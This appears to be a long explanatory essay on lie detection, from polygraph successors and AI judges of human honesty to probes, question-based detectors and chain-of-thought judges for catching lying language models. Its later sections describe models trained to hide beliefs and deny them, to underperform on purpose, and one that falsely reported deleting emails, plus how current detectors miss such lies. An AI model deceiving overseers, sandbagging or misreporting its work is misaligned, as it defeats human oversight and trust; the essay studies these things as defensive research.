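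The participants were 22 men and 10 women, and 22 of the 32 were white Europeans. Giovanni Buttarelli, then head of the EU's data protection watchdog, told The Intercept (2019) that he was concerned the system might discriminate by ethnic origin. O'Shea was unsure whether the software needed separate settings for people of different ethnic backgrounds.

Earlier results also leave Silent Talker's accuracy uncertain. O'Shea and colleagues cite accuracy rates of 74% to 87%. Janet Rothwell, who trained the original network as a doctoral student, told MIT Technology Review that it never exceeded 80% while she worked on it and broke down if the person wore glasses. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) puts the original approach's accuracy at only 43% to 54%.

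Even if the 2018 rates held at a real border, most of the people the system flagged would be honest when liars are rare. Among 10,000 travellers with ten liars, it would flag about seven of the liars and 2,440 honest people. About one in 330 flagged travellers would be lying, compared with one in 200 in the National Research Council's polygraph example. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also used a base rate argument to conclude that the system was very unlikely to work in practice.

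The project then tried the system on volunteers at borders in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Such a pilot can show whether the equipment works and how long an interview takes, but it can't measure accuracy unless somebody knows which travellers lied. The European Commission at first promoted the project as a success story, but after protests a spokesperson described it as purely a research project. One of the developers, Wasiq Khan, later filmed 100 volunteers to find out whether eye or face movements were more informative, according to Communications of the ACM.

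Other researchers looked for more realistic lies in videos of court trials. But they had to use the evidence and the verdict to label each statement as honest or deceptive, and verdicts can be wrong. A Texas jury rejected Steven Mark Chaney's truthful denials because of a bite mark, so researchers using this method would probably have labeled them as lies.

### Voices and pupils

Voice analysis has the worst record. Voice stress analysers look for tiny tremors that supposedly appear in the voice when a person lies. In one study that Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik describe, one of these devices identified only 15% of deceptive people, though without a false positive rate, this doesn't show that it was worse than chance. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions spent £2.4 million testing voice analysis before concluding that it was not useful.

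JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, called voice stress analysis "useless". According to the Federation of American Scientists (2021), the group said that a foil-covered cardboard box would be far cheaper and could still convince people that it was a working lie detector.

EyeDetect, from the Utah company Converus, films a person's eyes with infrared cameras while they answer questions on a screen. It measures small changes in eye movement and pupil size, on the theory that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth. Converus cited studies of up to 150 people in which the system was around 85% accurate. Charles Honts, a psychologist on the company's advisory board, told MIT Technology Review that the data came mostly from one laboratory and that he would be reluctant to use the system in the field until other researchers had replicated the results. The magazine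 doesn't report what the participants lied about or what they stood to lose, and without those details the 85% can't be applied to job applicants or suspects.

These tests can't tell liars from truthful people unless physiological changes correlate with deception, as a defender of the tests told The Intercept (2023), but a correlation only makes a test better than chance. A critic in the same article pointed out that an honest person may be stressed about not being believed. An honest person may also have to think hard about a vague question, so measuring mental effort instead of fear doesn't remove the problem.

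The US military has tested EyeDetect on Defense Intelligence Agency personnel, with mixed results, according to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization*. The Pentagon's credibility assessment centre then commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to build a new scoring algorithm, and Texas A&M University began field trials on a different population. Developers should test a system on new people before relying on it, but the agency in charge has promised the results only to "decision makers".

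Neuro-ID, a company that scores loan applicants by their mouse movements and keystrokes, reported fraud rates for different score bands, which are more useful to a buyer than overall accuracy. In a case study of 20,000 applications to an online shop, fewer than half of the applicants with the worst scores were fraudulent. In the next band the company described, only 10% were a fraud risk. The company advises clients to combine its scores with other information.

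### Asking a language model who is lying

A general-purpose language model needs no special training to give a verdict on whether the person in a transcript or video is lying. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, tested such verdicts in 12 studies with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, varying the topic, the medium, the share of liars and the persona they told the model to adopt.

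The model did best on people talking about their feelings towards friends, with an accuracy of 57.7%, and there it judged 71.7% of the statements truthful. When the people were answering questions about cheating, it judged more than three quarters of them to be lying cheats. In one study it was right about 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, according to Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone’s lying?*

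The model labelled 85.8% of liars as lying, which would look impressive if reported alone, but it also labelled 80.5% of honest people as lying. Its balanced accuracy was 0.53, and a label of "lying" from it is almost worthless as evidence. If 100 people out of 1,000 were lying, it would label about 86 liars and 725 honest people as lying. Someone with that label would have an 11% chance of being a liar, compared with 10% before the model was used.

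When a judge is this lopsided, its overall accuracy depends mostly on the share of liars in the test. When Markowitz and Levine used a realistic share of liars, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% on a set of interviews that people had judged correctly over 70% of the time.

Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small, cheap model from 2024 and is now several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) tested eight models, most of them somewhat newer, on 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. GPT-4.1 judged more than 90% of the reviews genuine. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before answering, was 74.5% accurate overall and almost equally accurate on real and fake reviews, but only when the prompt mentioned that a review might be deceptive. With a neutral prompt, it caught 59% of the fakes instead of 75%. The wording of the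 prompt is therefore part of the method, and the method needs a new test if the wording changes.

In *Lie detection and language models*, the blogger Philosophy bear (2026) gave the frontier model ChatGPT 5.6 Sol pairs of statements, one true and one false. The model was right about 110 of 159 pairs (69.2%). That is clearly better than chance, but choosing between two statements is easier than judging one. Under the simple statistical model that converts an AUROC of 0.9 into 82% correct verdicts, 69% on pairs corresponds to about 64% on single statements.

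### Whether lying leaves a trace in text

The hotel reviews may have made the task easier in another way. Researchers often take the honest reviews in such datasets from real customers and pay other people to write the fake ones. A model can then score well by distinguishing customers from paid writers. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, suspected that quirks like this in how the data were collected explained much of the earlier success in detecting lies from text.

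Participants wrote arguments for given statements and reported what they believed. An argument counted as deceptive if its author didn't believe the statement, even if the statement was true. This separates honesty from accuracy, as Ren and colleagues did for language models. In the later versions, in German and English, participants reported their beliefs both before and after writing, because arguing for a claim can change a person's mind.

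Earlier researchers had proposed that liars use fewer words such as "I" and "me", give less sensory detail and write more simply. In the new texts, these cues had almost no relation to deception. Some cues correlated weakly with lying in other datasets, but the cues that did so varied between datasets. The detection models that Velutharambath and colleagues tested, including large language models, did well on some older datasets but performed near chance on all the new ones.

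The language models, including the larger ones, tended to call most of the texts honest. Asking them to reason step by step made them call too many texts deceptive instead. Their stated reasons often relied on whether the claim was factually correct, so they were partly judging accuracy instead of honesty.

This is strong evidence against a universal set of verbal cues, but it doesn't prove that no lie can be detected from text. Writing an assigned argument is a mild form of lying. The writers risked nothing, and many people can argue a case they reject without much discomfort. A lie about something personal could produce more verbal cues.

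### An experiment with 94% accuracy

Philosophy bear's experiment is the best evidence for such a trace. It used the Miami University Deception Detection Database, for which 80 people each made four statements on video. They truthfully described someone they liked and someone they disliked, then falsely claimed to dislike the first person and like the second. People who watched the videos and guessed which statements were honest were right only 51.8% of the time.

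Philosophy bear used only the transcripts. It ran each one through a small language model, Ministral-3-8B, and used a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether the speaker was honest. This is the same technique as a probe, except that the suspected liar is the human speaker. Each time, the classifier was trained on seven eighths of the statements and predicted the rest. Philosophy bear ran three versions, each with more information about the speaker than the last.

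| Information available | Task | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The statement, and whether it expresses liking or dislike | Judge one statement | 74.8% |
| Two statements of the same kind by one speaker, exactly one of them false | Pick the lie | 87.4% |
| The same, plus the speaker's other two statements, labelled true or false | Pick the lie | 94.3% |

The first result matters most for ordinary use because it needed no other statements from the speaker. It is far above what people achieved with the full videos, so transcripts probably do carry a usable signal at least sometimes. Philosophy bear regards the 94.3% as provisional because information about the right answers may have leaked into the predictions.

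The classifier was probably detecting feelings rather than lying. If the model represented lying itself, the same pattern in its activity should separate true from false statements whether the speaker claimed to like or to dislike someone. Philosophy bear found that the two patterns were unrelated or even slightly opposed. Detecting feelings would explain this, because warmth suggests honesty when a speaker claims to like someone but lying when they claim to dislike someone. The method works here because each lie concerns the speaker's own feelings, so it may not work on a suspect who denies stealing a laptop.

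Philosophy bear argues that investigators could often obtain a suspect's earlier statements and find out which were true, or get the suspect to produce some. This is plausible for true statements, but known lies of the same kind are harder to find in somebody's emails. An examiner could ask the suspect to tell a few lies on purpose, somewhat as polygraph examiners use comparison questions. Lies told on request may not resemble real ones, but all the lies in this experiment were told on request.

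No investigator could guarantee that exactly one of two statements is false. If both are true, as an innocent suspect's would be, a method that picks the more suspicious statement would still pick one. The closed-set firearms tests had the same flaw. The 94.3% therefore can't be converted into a false positive rate for single statements. Under the simple model used above, it would correspond to about 87% correct on single statements. That estimate is probably too high, because the same calculation converts 87.4% to 79%, while the measured accuracy on single statements was 74.8%.

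The realistic use closest to the experiment is a loyalty test. An organisation could collect honest and dishonest descriptions of other people from each member of staff, then ask them to describe a leader. Philosophy bear calls the ability to detect hidden feelings "very bad", and it could do harm even if it never detected a lie about facts.

### What people do with the verdict

Most proposals leave the final decision to a person, so an AI judge's errors matter only to the extent that the person follows its verdicts. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, trained a classifier that was more accurate than people, then ran a large experiment that paid participants according to their decisions. Participants were reluctant to accuse anyone of lying without the classifier, but accusations rose when it was available.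 A minority asked for its verdict and consistently relied on it to accuse.

A later experiment by Riccardo Loconte and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) reports that 373 people each read ten short accounts of personal experiences, along with an AI system's verdict and how confident it was. The more confident the system was that an account was a lie, the more participants shifted towards believing the account. Participants were right only 76% of the time with a system that was 90% accurate on its own, and 57% of the time with one that was 54% accurate.

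The two results are compatible. Loconte's participants saw every verdict whether they wanted it or not, and had no money at stake. In the earlier experiment, the people who relied on the classifier had chosen to consult it. A border agency or employer that buys a lie detector has also chosen to consult one, so the earlier result may better predict what it would do. Its officers, who did not choose the system, might behave more like Loconte's participants.

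The software's error rates alone don't predict how many honest people will be accused, because users may reject its accusations. Doing so protects honest people if the system is poor but helps liars if it is good. Loconte's participants followed the more accurate system more closely, but the researchers had told them how accurate it was. Buyers of commercial systems may get less reliable information. Judee Burgoon, a researcher at the lie detection company Discern Science, told MIT Technology Review that such systems "cannot directly measure deceit". On its website, the company claimed that its algorithms were scientifically proven to detect deception better than any alternative, although nobody had independently replicated its accuracy figure of about 85%.

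Emmanuel Mervilus's case shows how trust in a machine can affect a jury's verdict. In 2006 Mervilus, accused of a robbery in New Jersey, volunteered for a polygraph to prove his innocence. His mother died in the days before the test, and he failed it. The officer who gave the test told the jury that he had never seen someone show signs of deception and later prove truthful. Mervilus served more than three years of an 11-year sentence before an appeals court threw out the conviction, finding that misplaced faith in the polygraph had swayed the jury. At his retrial in 2013, the jury acquitted him in 40 minutes.

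### The Pentagon's AI polygraph

The Pentagon's plan for an AI polygraph, called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next, appears in the 2027 budget request of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets people for security clearances. According to Stanciuc, the agency wants $30.3 million over five years, starting with $6.42 million in 2027, and Congress had not approved the request by late September 2026. The money would pay for contactless sensors and for software that scores the results. The agency intends to use them to vet staff and find insider threats.

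In 2023 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, chose two companies to work on prototypes. Presage Technologies measures heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, and Altec Research tracks head movement, facial skin temperature and pore activity. JASON had reviewed several kinds of remote sensing, including radar and thermal imaging, and found most of them unproven for detecting deception and none mature.

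DefenseScoop's *Defense Department moving to automate polygraph processes* describes what the unit asked companies for. The sensors had to be "validated against current CA measures", meaning credibility assessment measures, which in practice are mainly the polygraph. This is a sensible way to check whether a camera measures a pulse as well as a cuff does, but a camera that reproduced every polygraph reading would also reproduce the polygraph's mistakes. The unit also planned laboratory validation and wanted the whole system to outperform current methods, which is the right aim. Showing that it does would require testing it on people whose honesty or dishonesty the researchers had established independently.

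Automatic scoring could make verdicts more consistent, because software would apply one threshold to everyone, unlike the interpreters in the 1981 polygraph study. But consistent scoring can't separate liars from honest people whose bodies react the same way, and because spies are rare, most of the people it flags could still be honest.

The scope of the programme has become less clear. Declassified slides and earlier statements described AI tools that would analyse text, voices and faces to estimate trustworthiness. In *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, Sternstein (2026) reported on 5 October that DCSA, when asked about these plans, said its current polygraph research includes no generative AI, large language models, facial coding, micro-expression analysis or voice analysis. The agency said it would keep watching those technologies, but it did not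 address other models in the slides that look for patterns of "deceptive speech" in spoken and written language.

Dropping face and voice analysis removes some of the methods with the weakest support. The remaining parts still need their own evidence, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published accuracy figures for them. In July 2024, the journalist Todd Feathers asked for the accuracy results on the Presage and Altec prototypes in a public records request titled *DIU credibility assessment open solicitation submissions*. The department eventually sent a final response, but two years later public accounts of the programme still included no error rate for either prototype, only descriptions of what the sensors measure.

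## Lie detectors for language models

Researchers who build lie detectors for language models have published far more about the detectors' accuracy than the Pentagon has about that of its AI polygraph. Language models are also easier to experiment on than people. Researchers can ask a model the same question many times, erase the conversation between attempts and record what happens inside the network while it answers. Their main difficulty is working out what the model believes.

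### Training a probe

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe turns one layer's activations into a score. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the best-known recipe for a lie-detecting probe in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, built on it and describe the steps:

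1. The researchers take a simple statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale. They present it to the model as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
2. They record the activations for each token of the statement except the last five. The text might break off at "The blue whale is the", before it becomes clear whether the statement is true. This stops the probe from simply learning to recognise true sentences.
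3. They use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that best predict from the activations which instruction the model had received.

To judge a new reply, the researchers apply the weights to each token and average the results. For a reply of $T$ tokens, with activations $h_t$ at token $t$, weights $w$ and a constant $b$,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(w \cdot h_t + b\right)$$

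A high score means the activations resemble those that followed the deceptive instruction. The statements were identical in both halves of the training data, so the probe has only learned to tell the two instructions apart. The researchers still have to test whether it also detects lies.

To set a threshold, they run the probe on ordinary replies to harmless requests, which they assume to be honest, and choose the score that only 1% of those replies exceed. The false positive rate is then nominally 1%, but honest replies in more awkward situations may score much higher. In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson had to say whether the company knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but a probe built with Apollo's method flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the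 probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

### The Apollo result and its correction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught 96% of the lies in a set of role-playing scenarios, at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tried to replicate this in 2026 but could reproduce the figure only by copying what looked like an error in the released code.

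The method as described scores each ordinary reply by averaging its token scores, and sets the threshold so that 1% of replies exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and set the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceeded it.

The two thresholds can differ considerably. Suppose there are 95 long replies of 200 tokens each and five short ones of ten tokens each, and every token in the short replies scores very high. The short replies contribute only 50 of the 19,050 tokens. Those 50 all fit within the top 1% (about 190 tokens), so the pooled threshold falls below their scores. The probe then flags all five short replies, and the false positive rate is 5% instead of 1%.

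In the real data, correcting the calculation cut the detection rate from 96% to 73.2%, so the pooled threshold must have been too lenient. If 100 of 10,000 replies were lies and the false positive rate really was 1%, the corrected probe would catch about 73 lies and wrongly flag 99 honest replies.

The mistake does not affect AUROC figures, which don't depend on a threshold. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the Apollo probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests such as one in which a model conceals insider trading. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had also warned that small changes to the method could change the detection rate a lot. Other researchers could find the mistake because the code had been released. Making such mistakes possible to find is one reason PCAST wanted forensic researchers to release their data and software.

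### Asking questions and reading the reasoning

If a model behaves differently after lying, a detector can work without access to its activations. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How to Catch an AI Liar* by asking models 48 fixed yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie. Some were about lying, some were factual, and some were nonsense, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" The researchers reset the conversation after each question so that one answer could not influence the next, and used logistic regression to predict from the answers whether the model had lied.

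Pacchiardi and colleagues trained their lie detector only on GPT-3.5, which they had instructed to lie about factual questions. The detector also worked to some extent on other models and on lies that a model told in order to sell something. The researchers had not expected this and did not fully understand why it happened.

Cooney and colleagues asked the model whether it had lied in its last message, then applied a probe to the activations at its yes-or-no answer. In the training data, some models lied and confessed while others lied and denied it, so the probe could not rely on the answer alone.

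The other main approach is to have a second language model read the first one's chain of thought. Cooney and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Pro as the judge and gave it the first model's reasoning and answer, but not the system prompt, the background instructions that might have told the model to lie. The judge rated from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the model was lying, and they counted a rating of 8 or more as a lie.

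This method is easy to understand, and a person can check the passage the judge flagged. But it depends on the model writing down its reasoning, and on that reasoning being a fair guide to how the model reached its answer. On Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that does not reason before answering, the judge's balanced accuracy was only 0.53.

### Lies told on instruction

Cooney and colleagues first tested the detectors on prompted lies from 31 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models ranged from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Each model answered trivia questions, once with a prompt that encouraged honesty and once with a prompt that induced a lie. The researchers wrote 64 prompts of each kind, with motives that included pressure, role-play and direct orders. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral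 prompt, as evidence that it knew the truth.

All the detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The Apollo probe, the did-you-lie probe and the unrelated questions had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.84 across the models. The judge reached 0.95 or more on most of the strongest models. It may have improved with capability partly because some of the weakest models write no reasoning for it to read.

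These results are encouraging because a lie detector that got worse as models improved would be of little use on future models. But the models lied because a prompt told or pressured them to. Developers worry more about a model that acquires a hidden goal in training and lies to protect it.

### Lies learned in training

There are no confirmed examples of such a model to test on, so Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms, based on two Qwen models, with seven kinds of hidden behaviour between them. Models of one kind assume that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, they use the feminine form of the verb, but they deny knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Models of another kind deliberately make mistakes on maths questions, but only in English.

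To create each organism, the researchers wrote a prompt describing the behaviour, collected the replies and had another model tidy them up. They then trained the original model on those replies without the prompt. For the test, they asked the trained model directly about the hidden behaviour and added control questions that it should answer honestly, such as whether it knew the user's age.

The researchers also checked that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They discarded any reply whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the belief, and gave some models unfamiliar tasks that didn't mention the belief but where it would matter. The gender models acted on their belief in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other, and the maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of questions. In the same kind of test, an earlier team's model, trained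 to believe that the user was female, assumed a male user 23% of the time.

Detection was much worse than on prompted lies. The figures below are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
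| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance, but its AUROC was 0.75, which means it still tended to score lies above honest answers. Part of the problem was therefore the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary replies. The simple statistical model that converts an AUROC of 0.9 into 82% correct verdicts converts 0.75 into about 68%. But to find the threshold that achieves this, an auditor would need known lies from the model under investigation, and would then have little need for the detector.

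The chain-of-thought judge did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is partly an artefact. They kept only lies whose chain of thought revealed the model's belief, then tested a judge that reads chains of thought. Polygraph studies that rely on confessions have a similar flaw, because the selection of cases is linked to the method being tested. The 0.82 does not measure how well the judge would do on a model whose written reasoning didn't reveal its lies.

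The detectors also failed for different reasons. When the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender instructions in a prompt instead of through training, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still performed at about chance, so they apparently could not detect this kind of lie at all. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so the training seems to have caused its failure.

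### What the probes respond to

A probe can score well by picking up something that merely accompanies lying in the test data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such shortcuts in eight earlier probes. Models played characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist who says the Moon landing was staged, and the characters' answers were compared with truthful answers the same models gave as ordinary assistants. Most of the probes separated the two sets of answers well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94.

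In that comparison, however, all of the false answers and none of the true ones followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. When the researchers put the same character instruction before both true and false answers, the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.86 to 0.44 for an Apollo probe and from 0.90 to 0.33 for the did-you-lie probe. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tended to give true answers higher deception scores than false ones.

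A further test suggests that the two probes were reacting largely to whether the model was following instructions. The researchers asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared the probes' scores for a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. The probes again tended to rate the correct answer as less honest, with AUROCs of 0.17 and 0.14. Developers train models to be honest, so a model that lies is usually also disobeying, and a probe can easily detect disobedience instead of lying.

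Von Klinski and colleagues count a character's false statements as lies if the model's ordinary persona would contradict them. Someone who regards role-play as honest could excuse a probe that failed the character test, but that excuse doesn't apply to the bracket test, which involved no character. In a related result, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that its probes could distinguish two sets of instructions even when the model's reply made no claim that could be true or false.

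Better training data may solve part of the problem. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples that included orders to give wrong answers, so that obeying no longer always meant telling the truth. The probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on the character test and was perfect on the bracket test. The bracket result is weaker evidence, because they had designed the training data to remove exactly that shortcut. They expect that other shortcuts remain.

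A probe needs to detect lies rather than instructions to lie, because a model with a hidden goal would lie without being told to. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) compared prompted and spontaneous lies in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. Their probe was almost perfect at picking the lie from a pair of replies when a prompt had asked for the lie, but at or near chance when the model had lied spontaneously. They had only a small sample of spontaneous lies, but the gap was too large for that to explain it.

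Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the paired instructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in performance. They recommend choosing the wording to suit the kind of deception an organisation fears most. For example, instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on one set of MASK items from 0.37 to 0.70. But Cooney and colleagues saw no overall improvement from these more varied instructions across their own models.

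### When a false answer is not a lie

All these results depend on correct labels. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers do not yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

It can be hard to tell strategic deception from reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then go out and play. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice might do so by reflex, like the model trained to say that the sky is green, without representing anything about what Alice will believe.

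Role-play is another difficulty. Ren and colleagues tried to exclude obviously fictional scenarios from the MASK benchmark, but one item casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There has been an incident that only the agent knows about, and the President asks whether there was a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro began its reply "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight", then assured the President that everything was secure.

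MASK would label this reply dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. Smith and colleagues think Gemini was writing fiction, since a person answering a real question does not describe their own posture. They also asked several models whether the MASK prompts looked like ones they would receive in real use. The larger and newer models mostly judged them much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked to guess the job of the person who wrote a MASK prompt, Gemini often suggested an AI safety researcher.

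Ren and colleagues checked their automated labels against manual labels on 150 examples and found 86.4% agreement. They also took GPT-4o out of its role after it had answered and asked whether its answer had been true. Its reports matched the labels in 83.6% of cases, which is good evidence that the model often knew its statement was false. This doesn't show whether the model was trying to deceive anyone, because an actor would also admit after the play that the lines were untrue.

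Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, expecting this to make it lie about its identity. They found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen, whereas a model playing a MASK character almost always gave its real name once they told it to stop role-playing. Telling Gemini "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect as telling it that it was Qwen. They concluded that the original prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about what it was, which would make its answer honest.

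Researchers could try to settle such cases by questioning the model further, but a model that is keeping up a lie will also lie in reply. Observers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they have a fair idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. Nobody knows with similar confidence what a language model wants, if it wants anything.

### Why the workarounds fall short

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find each of them useful but insufficient.

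Researchers could look for known falsehoods and ignore intent. Cooney and colleagues do roughly this, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a similar rule. It counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Known falsehoods are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a detector for them would catch any strategy that relied on false statements. But researchers still have to establish what the model believed when it replied, so reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs remain problems.

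Researchers could take labels from the chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt that it is being deceptive. But any deception that the model does not write down would be labelled as honest behaviour. A detector could then get a perfect score by recognising only written plans to deceive, and the test would not show that it misses all other deception. Future models may also be able to plan a deception without writing it down.

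Training a belief into a model seems to offer more control, although it may change the model's behavior without changing its beliefs. Researchers have had some success training models on invented documents that present a false claim as fact, but the models do not always adopt the claim. If researchers also train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer check for it by simply asking the model. Models can also make false confessions. Cooney and colleagues asked an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B, which many earlier model organisms are based on, 22 questions about its goals and training. It confessed falsely on four of them, for example by claiming to have a hidden objective.

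The gender models partly avoid this problem, because their translations reveal a belief that the models deny. But Cooney and colleagues point out that their own approach is circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build tests only from lies that someone can already detect in at least one setting, and these may be the easier ones to detect.

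Researchers can also study models that act as well as talk. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated email and shopping applications and compared the models' reports with records of their actions. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of permitted queries before deleting any emails, then told the user that it had deleted them all. The records show that such a report is false, but not why the model made it, and Zhang and colleagues say that their labels describe observable behaviour, not intent. Smith and colleagues expect false reports in realistic settings to have more possible explanations, which can make the labels harder to assign.

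Finally, detectors trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that nobody can test it without examples of strategic deception, and that a developer would want evidence before withdrawing a model because of a probe's score. Detectors that did well on prompted lies did badly on trained and spontaneous ones, which gives some reason for pessimism.

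### The weak hope and the strong hope

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope for these detectors from a weak one. The strong hope is that a detector could support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a particular harmful goal. The weak hope is that a detector could be one useful tool among many in an audit, even if it detects something that only tends to accompany lying.

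The case for pursuing the strong hope is that the most dangerous models might be the hardest to catch by watching what they do. A model with a long-term plan would have to keep its goal in mind across many conversations while behaving well in nearly all of them. If auditors caught it doing something harmful, they could not easily tell whether it was following a plan or had made a one-off mistake. Evidence that it knowingly held the goal would help them decide.

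Current detectors are not accurate enough for this. On GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models in the study, the best detector that did not read the chain of thought had a balanced accuracy of 0.91. Suppose it caught 91% of lies and cleared 91% of honest answers, and an auditor thought a model's denial equally likely to be honest or a lie. If the detector cleared the denial, the probability that it was honest would rise to 91%, still short of 95%. That accuracy was also measured on lies that models were prompted to tell, and the same types of detector were far less accurate on lies that models were trained to tell. Asking more questions would help only to the extent that the detector's errors varied from one question to the next.

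The weak hope requires much less. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model's denial is a lie. The auditor uses a detector that catches 40% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest answers, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 0.65. A flag would raise the probability of a lie to about 31%, which could justify a closer look. Without a flag, the probability would only fall to about 7%.

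Supporters of the weak hope can also argue that audits aim to prevent harm, whatever the model believes. A probe that reacts more to disobedience than to dishonesty might still lead auditors to transcripts worth reading. And a model could have a harmful tendency without being aware of it. It would then deny the tendency honestly, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag the denial.

Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope far out of reach for now and the weak hope plausible. They are less sure that lie detectors deserve priority over other auditing methods, since work on more realistic model organisms would benefit all of these methods. Auditors can use a detector to decide which conversations to read first, since a false alarm then wastes only a few minutes. Skipping the other checks because the detector found nothing would be much riskier, yet some officials were inclined to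 do the same with employees who had passed a polygraph.

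## Language models as graders of other models' claims

Graders are language models that mark other models' claims as true or false. Testing them avoids the main difficulty in testing lie detectors, which is finding out what the speaker believes, because graders judge whether a claim is accurate.

### From an answer to a verdict

The simplest grader compares an answer with an answer key and decides whether the two mean the same thing, since an exact text comparison would reject correct answers that use different words. Without a key, the grader may get a reference document or search the web. It may also have to rely on what it learned in training, in which case its verdict is only another model's unverified claim.

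Developers usually split a long answer into separate claims before grading it. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) does this with models' answers to 3,135 questions about politics and current events. One model lists every checkable claim. A filter keeps the claims that make sense on their own, are specific enough to verify, contain a single assertion and reflect what the answer said. A grader built on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, then marks each claim true or false as of the date of the answer, searching the web if necessary.

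In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Viana Diniz and colleagues (2026) compared answers to medical questions with Cochrane reviews, which summarise the research on a clinical question. Their grader marks each claim as supported, contradicted or not supported. The last label is useful because a claim the review doesn't mention may still be true.

Even a small error rate in the grader can distort the results of such benchmarks, which readers tend to take as facts about the models. NewsBench reports that 41% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers contained at least one false claim, compared with 9% of ChatGPT's. Because the grader's errors add up over a long answer, a model that makes more claims would look less accurate. Claude's answers averaged 17 claims, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 11 or 12. If a grader wrongly failed 1% of true claims, it would find a falsehood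 in about 16% of entirely correct answers with 17 claims and about 11% of those with 11 or 12.

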